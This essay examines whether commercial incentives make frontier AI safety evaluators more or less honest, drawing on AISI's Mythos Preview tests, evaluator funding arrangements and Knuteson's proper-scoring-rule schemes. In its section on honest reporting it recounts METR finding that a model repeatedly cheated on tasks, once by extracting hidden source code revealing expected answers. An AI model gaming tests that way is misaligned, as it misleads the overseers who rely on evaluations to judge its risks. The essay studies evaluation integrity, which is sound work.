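# Do commercial rewards make safety evaluations of frontier AI more honest or less?

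## Who evaluates frontier AI systems and who pays them

A safety evaluation is a test or reasoned assessment of whether an AI system could cause serious harm and whether its safeguards work. Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, together with the software through which they act. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) limit the term to models no more than a year behind the best. Developers are the few companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, that build and sell these systems. An evaluator is whoever carries out the evaluation, inside or outside the developer.

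Most evaluators of frontier AI systems depend on the developers. Some draw a salary and hold shares, some collect a fee, and others take no money but can test very little until the developer gives them access. This dependence may make them less candid. Bruce Knuteson, however, has argued that researchers in science generally would report more truthfully if private investors funded them and they earned money from the products that rely on their findings.

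### One evaluation, from test to report

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published its own measurements of how well the model could break into computer networks. AISI had early access to the model, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. It had tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023, so it could compare the new model with earlier ones.

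AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* starts with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. These exercises test skills in isolation, but a real attack takes dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI had also built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance, and AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). It took over the whole network in three of them, which no model had done before, and completed an average of 22 steps. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged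 16.

The result alone does not establish how dangerous the model is, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had a way in, but could not say for sure whether the model could do the same to a well-defended network.

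Anthropic also tested the model. Its system card, the document that a developer publishes about a new model, describes how the company reaches a verdict. Specialists on its staff write up their findings, colleagues comment, and a company official called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination. The overall assessment also drew on results from outside testers, including governments. Anthropic then kept the model off general sale and gave it to a small number of partners for defensive security work. It said it did this because, in its own tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. AISI tested the model and published its results, but the decision to restrict it was Anthropic's, and the company said its safety policy had not required it.

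### What depends on the result

Evaluations inform decisions about how strong a new model's safeguards need to be, as well as whether to release it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. In its *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company treated it as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones. It shipped the model with the same expanded biological safeguards it had put on two earlier models. A finding that the model could also help with novel weapons would presumably have called for stronger safeguards.

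A favourable evaluation is worth money to a developer because it helps sell the model, apart from any use it has for safety. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) advertised the model's record scores on the company's main behavioural safety test and its testing by external evaluators before release, alongside its lower running costs and its skill at writing software.

Lawmakers have begun to rely on evaluations too. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists the American measures so far. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets the state designate qualified verification organizations but doesn't require developers to use one.

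### Honest and accurate

An evaluation is honest if its report matches what the evaluator believes based on the evidence and leaves out nothing that would change a reader's conclusion. It is accurate if it matches the facts, and an evaluation can easily have one of these qualities without the other.

An honest evaluator can still be wrong. Anthropic admitted in the Mythos Preview system card that it had found oversights late in testing that put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities. It also said that its verdicts relied increasingly on subjective judgment, because the model had maxed out many of the tests with clear scores.

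Honest results can also become outdated quickly, because they apply only to the version tested. In April, Mythos Preview failed AISI's second simulation, an industrial network called "Cooling Tower". AISI cautioned against reading too much into the failure because the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections before reaching the industrial controls. About a month later, a newer version of the model solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, according to AISI figures quoted in ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AI tests*.

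The second half of the definition, about leaving nothing out, matters because a true report can still mislead. In June 2026 the nonprofit METR tried to measure the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, counting length as the hours a skilled person would need. The model cheated repeatedly, in one task by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours. The estimate rose to 71 hours if METR threw those attempts out and to more than 270 if it counted them as successes. METR (2026) published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. If it had published only the first, it would have followed its usual procedure and said nothing false, but readers would still have thought it had a reliable estimate.

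A biased evaluator can be right by luck. An evaluator who wants to please the developer and declares every new model free of catastrophic risk will have a perfect record until the first catastrophe. Honesty is therefore hard to judge from results alone, which is a large part of why people look at evaluators' incentives instead.

### Conflicts of interest

An evaluator has a conflict of interest when it stands to gain or lose by what its evaluation concludes. Suppose a mechanic inspects a used car for a buyer, but the seller chooses and pays the mechanic. A clean report brings more work from the seller, and a damning one may end it. A mechanic who hopes to do the repairs also has a conflict of interest, but has a reason to find faults. Either mechanic may be scrupulous, because the conflict comes from the arrangement and exists even if it never affects a report.

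Incentive alignment means arranging rewards so that a person gains by doing what serves those affected by the work. For example, a car buyer might pay a flat fee to a mechanic who will never repair the car and who can expect more business from the buyer only if the car turns out as described. This is a clear improvement, but the brakes also matter to people in oncoming cars, who have not hired anyone to check them.

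The conflict of interest in frontier AI starts inside the developer. Brundage and colleagues describe a company that pursues capability, speed and market position while also deciding whether its own system is too risky to release. Safety teams can come under pressure to test less or sign off early to meet the launch date.

### Who bears the cost of a wrong evaluation

An evaluation can miss a danger or report one that does not exist, and people differ in which of these hurts them more.

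An evaluation that misses a danger is much worse for the public than one that raises a false alarm. Someone whose hospital goes offline in an AI-run cyberattack may never have bought anything from the developer, and had no say in the system's release. A false alarm also harms the public by delaying useful products, but few people notice the delay.

Evaluation errors in either direction harm customers. If an evaluator overlooks a flaw, customers get faulty output or have their data stolen, and a court may later find that they were negligent to rely on the system. If the evaluator exaggerates a flaw, customers face unnecessary restrictions. Most customers cannot test a frontier model themselves, so they probably have the clearest interest of any group in accurate evaluations.

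Investors can lose only what they put in, however much harm the system does to others, while their gains grow with sales. A false alarm costs them money immediately. They would certainly want to hear about a danger big enough to ruin the company, but someone about to buy shares wants the bad news out now, while someone about to sell would prefer it to wait.

The developer's staff, including in-house evaluators, resemble the investors but depend more on a single firm. Their salaries, reputations and often a good part of their savings are tied to it. They are also members of the public and would suffer in a disaster like everyone else.

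An evaluator who serves one of these groups well may serve another badly. If the evaluator's income rises and falls with the developer's revenue, it is likely to reflect the interests of investors, and to some degree customers, far better than those of people who never bought the product.

### Four positions an evaluator can hold

Kalkar and colleagues observe that developers largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays for it and what the public sees. It helps to consider these powers separately, because an evaluator can be free of one but still subject to another.

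| Position | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee with equity (shares, or rights to shares, in the developer) | The developer, in salary and shares | The developer | The developer |
| Contractor | The developer, in fees | The developer | Depends on the contract; no common standard exists |
| Donor-funded outsider | Donors | The developer, by granting or refusing access | The evaluator writes; the developer reviews and can sometimes block |
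| Government body | Taxpayers | The government, though early access may depend on the developer | The government body |

The consulting firm Accenture is the most prominent contractor. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Accenture staff would evaluate its models from inside Anthropic, and acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying for the work and says that pooled or government money would be better.

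Donors fund METR, which reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It tests Anthropic's models under an unpaid agreement, but developers are still involved in its evaluations. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to test the model and drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR reported that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but cautioned the public against treating the arrangement as formal oversight.

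An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. The term applies regardless of who pays, so it covers both contractors and donor-funded outsiders. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* explains that, until recently, outside testers mostly probed models through an external interface before release, which reveals little about how a developer uses and governs its models internally. OpenAI named its first four embedded organizations in November 2026. Critics told NPR that the access was far narrower than the company had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

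More than 100 researchers and heads of organizations had by then signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what would make such work credible. They want evaluators to keep full editorial control, refuse any payment or reward that depends on their findings, and have funding they can count on after an unflattering report. The last demand goes further than the ban on contingent payment, because even if an evaluator is paid a flat fee, the renewal of its contract might still depend on what it finds.

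## The argument that profit makes scientists honest

The evaluators who signed that open letter want no part of their pay to depend on what they find. In *Capitalist Science*, Knuteson (2011) proposed nearly the reverse for scientists, who would earn money, along with their backers, when their findings held up and lose it when they didn't. Knuteson had worked in particle physics and was writing about how to pay for basic research, but the proposal is relevant to safety evaluations because it includes a mathematical argument that people who care only about money would report exactly what they believe.

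### The complaint about citations and grants

Taxpayers pay for basic science and anyone may read the results, so Knuteson calls the present system socialist. Young scientists win promotion by publishing often and collecting citations, which are of no use to the taxpayer. Senior scientists advise the government on which projects to fund, and have a reason to favour proposals that resemble their own work. Politicians have to win the next election, but a discovery may take a decade to bring any benefit. Knuteson wants to change these incentives, and doesn't blame anyone for responding to them.

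Knuteson also complains that very few papers state how much readers should revise their confidence in a hypothesis. Without that number, nobody can later work out how much a study contributed to getting the answer right, or pay its authors accordingly.

The complaint about citations has held up well. In *Can economic approaches to science do away with epistemic virtue?*, Uygun Tunc and Pritchard point to research showing that citation counts don't distinguish studies that replicated from studies that failed to. They also cite the philosopher Remco Heesen's model of academic competition, in which scientists put speed and impact ahead of reproducibility. Anyone who fears that profit would corrupt science should also consider how badly the existing rewards work.

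### The levy and the database

Knuteson wanted Congress to pass a law that would take a small share of companies' revenue, perhaps 1%, starting about ten years later. All of it would go to the people responsible for the knowledge behind the companies' products. If the American economy had reached $20 trillion a year by then, these people would share $200 billion a year. The prospect of that money would lead investors to fund research in the meantime, much as they fund companies that aren't yet profitable.

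Scientists would publish by changing a number in a public database, which lists hypotheses and the current probability assigned to each. A new hypothesis starts with a two-week auction in which anyone can submit a secret estimate, and the geometric mean of the estimates becomes the starting probability. After that, a team that finishes a study replaces the current probability with its own and attaches a paper explaining why. There is no peer review, but anyone who thinks a probability is wrong can correct it and hope to profit from the correction.

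A company that sells a product would have to name the hypotheses that must be true for the product to work. The levy on that product would go to the authors who raised belief in those hypotheses, in proportion to how far they raised it, and authors who lowered belief would owe money. An author's claim on future revenue would last fifty years, and Knuteson expects authors with a lot at stake to need insurance. An administrative agency would settle disputes, including those over which hypotheses a product depends on.

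### One payout, worked through

Knuteson illustrates the scheme with an imaginary cancer treatment that earns $4.2 billion in 2020, so the 1% levy comes to $42 million. The treatment depends on three hypotheses. Mary suspects that various cancers share a common feature, Kathy suspects that a certain kind of substance can alter it, and Sarah suspects that such a substance could stop cancer cells from replicating.

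The scheme measures a study's contribution in powers of ten. Raising a probability from 0.001 to 0.01 adds one unit of information, and so does raising it from 0.01 to 0.1. In general, a study that moves the probability from p₀ to p contributes log₁₀(p/p₀) units.

| Author | Belief before | Belief after | Units of information | Payout to the author's company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn | 0.000206 | 0.03 | 2.2 | $8.8 million |
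| Mary | 0.03 | 0.9999999 | 1.5 | $6.2 million |
| Kathy | 0.00000728 | 0.9999999 | 5.1 | $20.9 million |
| Sarah | 0.0299 | 0.999 | 1.5 | $6.2 million |

Kathy's study multiplied belief in her hypothesis by about 137,000, or 5.14 units on a base-10 logarithmic scale. Taking all three hypotheses from their starting probabilities to near certainty required 10.35 units. Her company therefore receives 5.14/10.35 of the $42 million, which is $20.9 million. It gets almost half the money because her result was the most surprising.

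Dawn, who works for a competitor, tests Mary's hypothesis with a quick, rough analysis before Mary is ready to publish. This raises the hypothesis's probability from about 1 in 5,000 to 3 in 100. Mary's much more thorough study then settles the question, but the probability has less far to move by then, so her company earns less than Dawn's.

Later a scientist called Anne thinks she has found an error in Mary's work and lowers the probability from 0.9999999 to 0.9999. She is mistaken and loses about $200. The loss is small because she barely changed the probability. Lowering it to 0.01 would have cost her about $8 million.

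The logarithm has a practical advantage over counting papers. Units of information add up, so a team that splits one study into two earns the same total. Less reassuringly, Dawn's payout shows that a rough result published early can earn more than a careful one published late. Heesen found much the same fault in academic science, using a model. However, Dawn moved the number only as far as her evidence justified, and the payment formula gave her a good reason to stop there.

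### Why an honest report pays best

Knuteson says that a simple calculation shows honesty to be the best policy, but leaves it out. It goes as follows. The database gives a hypothesis the probability p₀. An author completes a study and now believes that the probability is q. She can enter any number p she likes. If the hypothesis turns out to be true she receives R log(p/p₀), and if it turns out to be false she receives R log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)), where R stands for the revenue at stake and is the same in both cases. Either amount can be negative, in which case she has to pay. Her expected payoff is

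E(p) = R [ q log(p/p₀) + (1 − q) log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) ].

To find the report that maximizes this, differentiate with respect to p. The starting value p₀ was fixed before she reported, so it drops out:

dE/dp = R [ q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p) ].

This uses natural logarithms, but another base would only change the scale. The expression equals zero when q(1 − p) = p(1 − q), which simplifies to p = q. It is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above q, so the maximum is at p = q, and she does best on average by entering exactly what she believes.

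For example, suppose the database gives a probability of 0.5, the author believes it is 0.8, and each tenfold change in probability is worth $10 million.

| Probability reported | Payoff if true | Payoff if false | Expected payoff, given a belief of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | +$1.46 million | −$2.22 million | +$0.73 million |
| 0.8 | +$2.04 million | −$3.98 million | +$0.84 million |
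| 0.9 | +$2.55 million | −$6.99 million | +$0.64 million |
| 0.99 | +$2.97 million | −$16.99 million | −$1.02 million |

An author who exaggerates and reports 0.99 gains less than an extra $1 million if she is right but loses an extra $13 million if she is wrong. An author who learned nothing from her study still believes 0.5, so she does best to leave the number unchanged, which earns her nothing.

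A payment formula with this property is a proper scoring rule. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, define it as a rule that makes truthful reporting optimal for the forecaster, whatever she believes. Many plausible-looking rules are not proper. Suppose a forecaster earned the probability she had given to whatever happened, so that a report of 0.8 paid 0.8 if the event occurred and 0.2 if it didn't. If she thought the event more likely than not, she would do best to report 1. Knuteson's formula avoids this problem because it uses the logarithm of that probability. As *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains, the logarithm penalizes confident mistakes severely, and a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets a score of minus infinity.

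The result depends on two assumptions, both of which Knuteson states. The first is that the author is risk neutral, meaning she cares only about the average payoff. Most people also dislike the chance of a large loss. In the table above, reporting 0.7 instead of 0.8 lowers the expected payoff by only about $110,000 but cuts the possible loss from $4 million to $2.2 million, so many people would report 0.7. Knuteson accepts that risk-averse scientists would systematically understate their results by staying too close to the number already in the database.

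Other proper scoring rules have the same weakness. In an example from Liu and Saona, an analyst believes that a project has a 75% chance of success. Honestly reporting 75% pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average, while reporting 50% pays 75 either way. A sufficiently risk-averse analyst will report 50%. Liu and Saona show how to adjust the payments so that honesty is optimal again, but this requires knowing how risk-averse the analyst is.

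The understatement always moves the reported result towards what people already think. If most people believed an AI system was safe, and a cautious evaluator under this scheme found strong evidence that it wasn't, the evaluator would report a weaker warning than the evidence supported. A company with hundreds of entries in the database could average out its losses and so be more candid than a single scientist, which is one argument for Knuteson's investors.

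The other assumption is that R is the same whether the hypothesis turns out to be true or false. Knuteson specifies hypotheses with "equal expected revenue streams" and says this may be plausible in some cases. Prediction markets can guarantee this equality by design. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) describes a popular type, devised by the economist Robin Hanson, in which a trader who moves the probability of the eventual outcome from p to p′ receives b log(p′/p). This is Knuteson's formula with b in place of R. The market's rules fix b at the same value for every outcome, but R depends on what companies manage to sell, and a hypothesis that leads to a product will usually bring in more revenue than its negation.

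### Selling answers through an exchange

Five years later, Knuteson (2016) replaced the scheme. *The Solution to Science's Replication Crisis* describes the earlier version as a hybrid of socialist and capitalist science. The new one needs no levy or act of Congress, because scientists sell what they know directly to people who need it. Knuteson imagines a drug company that reads a promising article in a distinguished journal and spends a year and $1 million following it up before realizing the finding is basically wrong. The company could instead have spent ten days and $10,000 on a few well-chosen questions.

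A companion paper, Knuteson's *Blunt Honesty, Incentives, and Knowledge Exchange* (2016), explains how the sale works. Buyers can't judge the value of information without seeing it, and have no reason to pay after seeing it. An exchange solves this by holding money from both sides. The buyer posts a question, specifies what counts as an answer (for instance, a molecule with its full structure) and hands over $100 plus a $100 deposit. The seller submits an answer along with $50 of her own. Neither learns who the other is. The exchange keeps $50 as its fee and passes the answer on, and the buyer has until an agreed date to show whether it was right.

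If the buyer shows that the answer was right, the seller gets her $50 back plus another $50. If the buyer shows that it was wrong, she loses her $50. The buyer recovers the deposit in both cases. If the buyer fails to produce convincing evidence by the deadline, the seller gets her $50 back and the buyer forfeits the deposit.

Most of the design is meant to stop people from cheating on the verdict. The buyer pays $100 whether the answer is right or wrong, so the buyer gains nothing within the exchange by calling a good answer bad. The exchange also collects the same fee either way. If a seller loses her stake, the money goes to charity, so that neither party judging her answer profits from her failure. The seller is anonymous, so she can give an unwelcome answer without offending an employer or a colleague.

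The exchange reveals less information than the database would. A seller who thinks her answer has a probability q of being right expects to make 50q − 50(1 − q) = 100q − 50 dollars, which is positive whenever q is above one half. The buyer can infer from the sale that she thinks her answer is more likely right than wrong, but not whether she is 55% or 99% sure.

The exchange also controls only the money that passes through it. Knuteson admits in a note that outside economic incentives may still lead a seller to give a deliberately wrong answer, or a buyer to lie about the answer she received. A $50 stake will not deter a seller who can make a fortune elsewhere if the buyer believes a false answer.

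In *Capitalist science*, a blog post about the exchange, the statistician Andrew Gelman found the idea interesting. But he doubted that it would suit research like his own, which tends to describe and interpret and makes few claims that are simply true or false. Knuteson replied that the exchange could handle more kinds of questions than a prediction market, and that companies seemed more willing to pay for answers that did not automatically become public.

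Some of Gelman's readers raised harder problems. One who works in the pharmaceutical industry wrote that drug companies will pursue a lead with a 5–10% chance of success. A scientist with such a lead has something worth buying, but at even stakes she would expect to lose money by selling it. Another reader pointed out that the scheme assumes a buyer who wants the truth. A tobacco company would pay for evidence that smoking is harmless and would not want to expose its errors. This objection challenges a central part of Knuteson's design, which relies on the buyer to check the answer. It is much weaker when the buyer is about to stake a million dollars of its own on that answer.

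Recent work on AI includes proposals similar to both of Knuteson's schemes. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes that software hold back part of an AI scientist's payment until an independent laboratory has reproduced the result, and warns that the AI scientist and its auditor might collude and split the money. In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) design a market for questions that no outside event will settle, such as which of two language models is better at a task. Traders earn money for accurate beliefs and for submitting evidence, in this case test questions with answers, and the evidence then decides the outcome. Hossain and colleagues prove that a trader can gain only a little by withholding evidence. To catch fabricated evidence, they rely on an AI judge whose rulings other traders can challenge by staking money.

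### Whether commercial research hides its results

Knuteson's argument is about what researchers say once they decide to report, but much of the philosophical objection to commercial science is about results that never appear. Bright and Heesen (2023), in *To be Scientific is to be Communist*, argue that commercial research is often a worse source of knowledge than academic research, and that much of it isn't even science. "Communist" refers to a norm, which the sociologist Robert Merton described in 1942, that scientists should make their work freely available and let others criticize it. Up to 95% of scientists have endorsed this norm in surveys.

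Bright and Heesen accept that the pressure to publish tempts academics to search their data for anything that looks significant. But they argue that academics have to share their results to get any credit, while a company shares when it suits the company. It can drop a line of research that starts to look bad, or publish the favourable studies and withhold the others. Bright and Heesen cite research on smoking, sugar and fossil fuels, where companies used selective publication to create doubt about findings they knew to be well established. They think clever legislation can't fix this while misleading people remains profitable, because companies can afford to lobby and to hire the best lawyers.

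This objection affects Knuteson's two schemes differently. Under the 2011 scheme, anyone can read the database for free, and a company can collect its share of the levy only by publishing. Knuteson expected this to make science more open, and it probably would, except where publishing would lose a company more in sales than it could collect from the levy. Under the 2016 scheme, only the buyer needs to see the answer, so an AI developer could buy a blunt and accurate opinion of its own model's dangers and keep it secret.

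In *The Case against Public Science*, Kealey argues that governments don't need to fund research. He cites a 2003 OECD study, which found that privately funded research raised economic growth and publicly funded research did not. He also rejects the premise that industry is secretive. In one survey he cites, ten of eleven American steel companies regularly traded proprietary information with rivals. In another, 102 firms traced 23% of their important innovations to such exchanges. Companies trade because they get information in return, and because a firm that contributes nothing to a field soon loses the ability to understand what others are doing in it.

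This evidence is good, but it only concerns technical know-how. Two steelmakers can both gain by swapping production methods, but a company that publishes evidence of its own product's dangers gets nothing comparable in return. Victoria Harden, a former chief historian of America's National Institutes of Health, made a similar point when she replied to Kealey that drug companies are reluctant to publish negative findings about potentially profitable drugs, even with government oversight. Kealey answered that it was hard to call her categorically wrong, and agreed that society can't leave research solely to for-profit companies. He would rather rely on foundations and charities. David Guston, a science policy scholar, doubted that they had enough money for science as a whole. He estimated that American foundations would have to increase their research spending more than tenfold to replace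 federal spending on civilian research.

Scholars who study industry funding disagree as sharply as Kealey and his critics. In *What, Me Worry?*, Holman (2021) compared two fields that examine it. Research policy scholars, who mostly work in economics departments and business schools, generally consider partnerships between companies and universities beneficial, while philosophers of science overwhelmingly consider them harmful. Scholars in the two fields hardly read each other's work. Holman took a review article from each field, both with more than 100 references, and found no source in common.

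Holman traces the disagreement largely to what each field looks at. Research policy scholars study thousands of scientists at a time, so they count publications and rank journals. By those measures, academics who work with industry do well, at least until such projects take up more than 30–40% of their work. But a biased study in a leading journal also counts as a success. Holman gives the example of a trial of the antiviral drug remdesivir, whose protocol was developed with help from the manufacturer's employees. A leading medical journal published the trial, which was cited over 500 times in three months. Neither the journal's standing nor the citation count shows whether the researchers were right to change the trial's main outcome measure partway through. Where research policy scholars have looked at openness, their results support Bright and Heesen, because academics with industry funding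 were twice as likely to refuse requests for data or materials.

Philosophers have mostly chosen cases in which something went wrong. Nearly all of these come from research that regulators use, where a company has to produce evidence that might stop it from selling its own product. Holman thinks this gives philosophers a distorted view of commercial research as a whole, but he finds the research policy scholars' optimism harder to defend, because their methods could hardly detect a problem if there were one.

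Philosophers have neglected the cases that favour Knuteson. Oil companies pay for a lot of geology to decide where to explore, and drug companies do early research to decide which compounds to pursue. A company that deceives itself in this kind of work wastes its own money, so it has good reason to want the truth. Knuteson's drug company, which checks a finding before committing a million dollars, is in this position. But when a company needs evidence to persuade a regulator or a customer, a favourable finding is worth money to it as soon as they believe it.

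## What changes when the scientist certifies a product for sale

A safety evaluation has to serve both purposes. The developer wants to know whether its system is dangerous, and it also wants evidence that will persuade customers and governments that the system is safe. Knuteson's proof that honesty pays best is about a scientist who has no reason to prefer one answer to the other. It carries over to an evaluator only if:

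- the evaluator earns as much for being right about a dangerous system as for being right about a safe one;
- the public eventually finds out which kind of system it was;
- evaluators who turn out to be wrong really do pay;
- anyone who disbelieves an evaluation can bet against it;
- the money at stake reflects the harm to everyone the system affects, including people who never bought it.

Knuteson's database has rules meant to ensure that some of these conditions hold. Evaluators of frontier AI don't work under such rules, and each condition fails for them at least some of the time.

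### Revenue that depends on the answer

Knuteson's levy falls on products that people buy, so an evaluator earns money when a system passes its evaluation and goes on sale. A system that fails may never earn any money to share with the evaluator who stopped it.

A formula in Knuteson's appendix multiplies the score for each hypothesis by the revenue from products that rely on it. Knuteson then assumes that all the revenues are equal. The calculation below drops that assumption and applies the formula to a safety evaluator, a case Knuteson did not consider.

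Suppose the database gives a probability of p₀ that a system is safe, and an evaluator believes that the probability is q. If the system proves safe, products that rely on its safety will bring in R₁. If it proves dangerous, products that rely on that fact will bring in R₀. When she reports p, her expected payoff is

E(p) = R₁ q log(p/p₀) + R₀ (1 − q) log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)).

Differentiating with respect to p gives

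dE/dp = R₁q/p − R₀(1 − q)/(1 − p),

which is zero when R₁q(1 − p) = R₀(1 − q)p. Solving for p gives the report that pays her best:

p* = R₁q / (R₁q + R₀(1 − q)).

If the two revenues are equal, they cancel, and p* = q as before. If they differ, she does best by reporting her honest odds multiplied by R₁/R₀. An evaluator who puts the probability of safety at 0.6 has odds of 1.5 to 1. If R₁, the revenue tied to safety, is ten times R₀, she reports odds of 15 to 1, or a probability of about 0.94.

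| Revenue if safe : revenue if dangerous | Best report if she believes 0.6 | Best report if she believes 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 2 : 1 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| 10 : 1 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Revenue only if safe | 1 | 1 |
| 1 : 10 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

The fourth row is the closest to a release decision. When R₀ is zero, the scientist does best to report complete certainty that the system is safe, even if she thinks it is probably dangerous. R₀ also sets her penalty for wrongly calling a dangerous system safe, so she loses nothing if she is wrong.

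The last row shows that financial incentives can also cause false alarms. A company that sells defences against AI-run cyberattacks will make more money if a new model is dangerous, and so might a rival developer. If such a company evaluated the model and earned ten times as much from a dangerous result, it would report 0.13 when its honest estimate was 0.6.

Readers can correct for a bias if they know its size. For example, if the ratio is 10 to 1 and the report is 0.94, they can divide the odds by ten and recover 0.6. But they can't do this when R₀ is zero, because the report is the same whatever the evaluator believes. The ratio is also hard to know in practice, since it depends on future sales and contracts. Nobody pays AI evaluators by this formula, so the figures show the direction of the bias but give little information about its size in any real evaluation.

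An evaluator can also have a stake in the decision, besides any reward for accuracy. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who plans to hold a ceremony in the park but will rent a banquet hall if rain is likely. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. An ordinary scoring rule rewards the forecaster for accuracy, but he still has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain just enough to change the mayor's mind.

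A small payment can be enough to make an evaluator exaggerate a model's safety. Suppose a developer will release a model if the evaluator reports at least a 0.9 probability that it is safe. The evaluator believes the probability is 0.8, and the logarithmic rule changes her payment by $1 million for each tenfold change in the probability she assigned to the actual outcome. Small exaggerations carry little penalty under this rule, so raising her report to 0.9 lowers her expected payment by only about $19,000. If she expects a $50,000 follow-up contract once the model is released, she has a financial reason to report 0.9.

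Boutilier's solution is for the mayor to make an extra payment that cancels out whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. To set the payment exactly, she has to know how much he gains. If she has only a rough idea, she can limit his temptation to misreport but can't in general remove it.

### Warnings that nobody can check

Bets on safety evaluations often can't be settled because nobody can find out who won. If an evaluator warns that a model is dangerous and the developer holds it back, nobody learns whether the warning was right.

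Economists and computer scientists have studied this settlement problem in decision markets, where people bet on what would happen under each possible decision before someone chooses one. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who wants to hire whichever of two programmers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives programmer A a 60% chance and programmer B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If she says so, the manager will still hire B, and she'll earn nothing because nobody will see how A would have done. She does better if she understates B's chance so that the manager hires A, then collects a reward for being right about A.

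A release decision can tempt an evaluator to soften a warning in much the same way. Suppose again that the developer releases a model if the final estimate of safety is at least 0.9. The current estimate is 0.95, but an evaluator finds evidence that lowers her own estimate to 0.7. If she reports 0.7, the developer holds the model back, the bet is void, and she earns nothing. If she reports 0.9, the developer releases the model and the bet stands. At $1 million for each tenfold change, she can expect to make about $74,000, because she has moved the estimate in the right direction. A rule that rewards honesty in an ordinary forecast would pay her in this case to let through a model that she thinks has a 30% chance of being dangerous.

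Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can make honesty strictly the best policy only if every possible decision has some chance of being taken, whatever the forecasts are. The market then has to scale up the rewards when an unlikely decision is taken. If the developer would release a model only 1% of the time after a bad report, the market would multiply the evaluator's score by 100 when the model is released, so that on average she'd earn as much as if release were certain. In *Securities Based Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) design a version in which people trade securities as they would on an ordinary exchange, but decisions still have to be partly random.

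A company can reasonably leave a choice between two marketing campaigns partly to chance, but not the release of a model that its evaluators think could help someone build a biological weapon. Chen and colleagues also show that the market organizer's maximum possible loss grows without limit as the chance of an unwelcome decision approaches zero. A developer might release a model to a few trusted customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and use the results to settle some bets. This would reveal faults that turn up in ordinary use, but not what criminals would have done with the model.

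Releasing a model doesn't always show whether its safety evaluation was accurate. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and the evaluator's contract lasts two years. The chance of two years without a catastrophe is then about 98%. If the risk were only 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance would be about 99.98%. When the contract ends, the client will almost certainly have no way to tell an evaluator who gave the right figure from one who understated the risk a hundredfold.

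*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) offers a partial answer with a market that never needs to observe the outcome. People make predictions one after another, and after each prediction the market has some chance of closing. When it closes, it pays most of them according to how well their predictions match the last one, because the last forecaster has seen all the others and so has the most information. This could work for a model that never goes on sale. But the final forecast is used in place of the true outcome, so the last forecaster must have adequate access to the model and no stake in its release. If all the available experts hope for work from the same few developers, the market may reward them for agreeing with one another's bias.

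It's easier to get an honest recommendation from a single expert than honest probabilities from many. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Othman and Sandholm that a decision-maker can reward one expert so that she truthfully names the best option. For an AI model, the decision-maker might pay a flat fee for advice against release and a larger fee for advice in favour. An expert who advised in favour would owe a heavy penalty if the model then caused serious harm, so the scheme works only if someone can collect the penalty.

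### Losses that nobody can collect

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed what happens when people can cause more harm than they can pay for. Lawyers call such people judgment-proof, because a court can order them to pay but can't get money they don't have. Someone with $30,000 who might cause a $100,000 accident will treat it as a $30,000 accident. An electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because the most it can lose is $100 million.

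Whether a company can pay for the harm it causes affects how much it will spend on safety. In Shavell's model, the right amount of precaution minimizes x + p(x)L, where x is the cost of the precaution, p(x) is the chance of an accident after taking it, and L is the harm. A company that can't pay L will instead minimize x + p(x)y, where y is the value of its assets.

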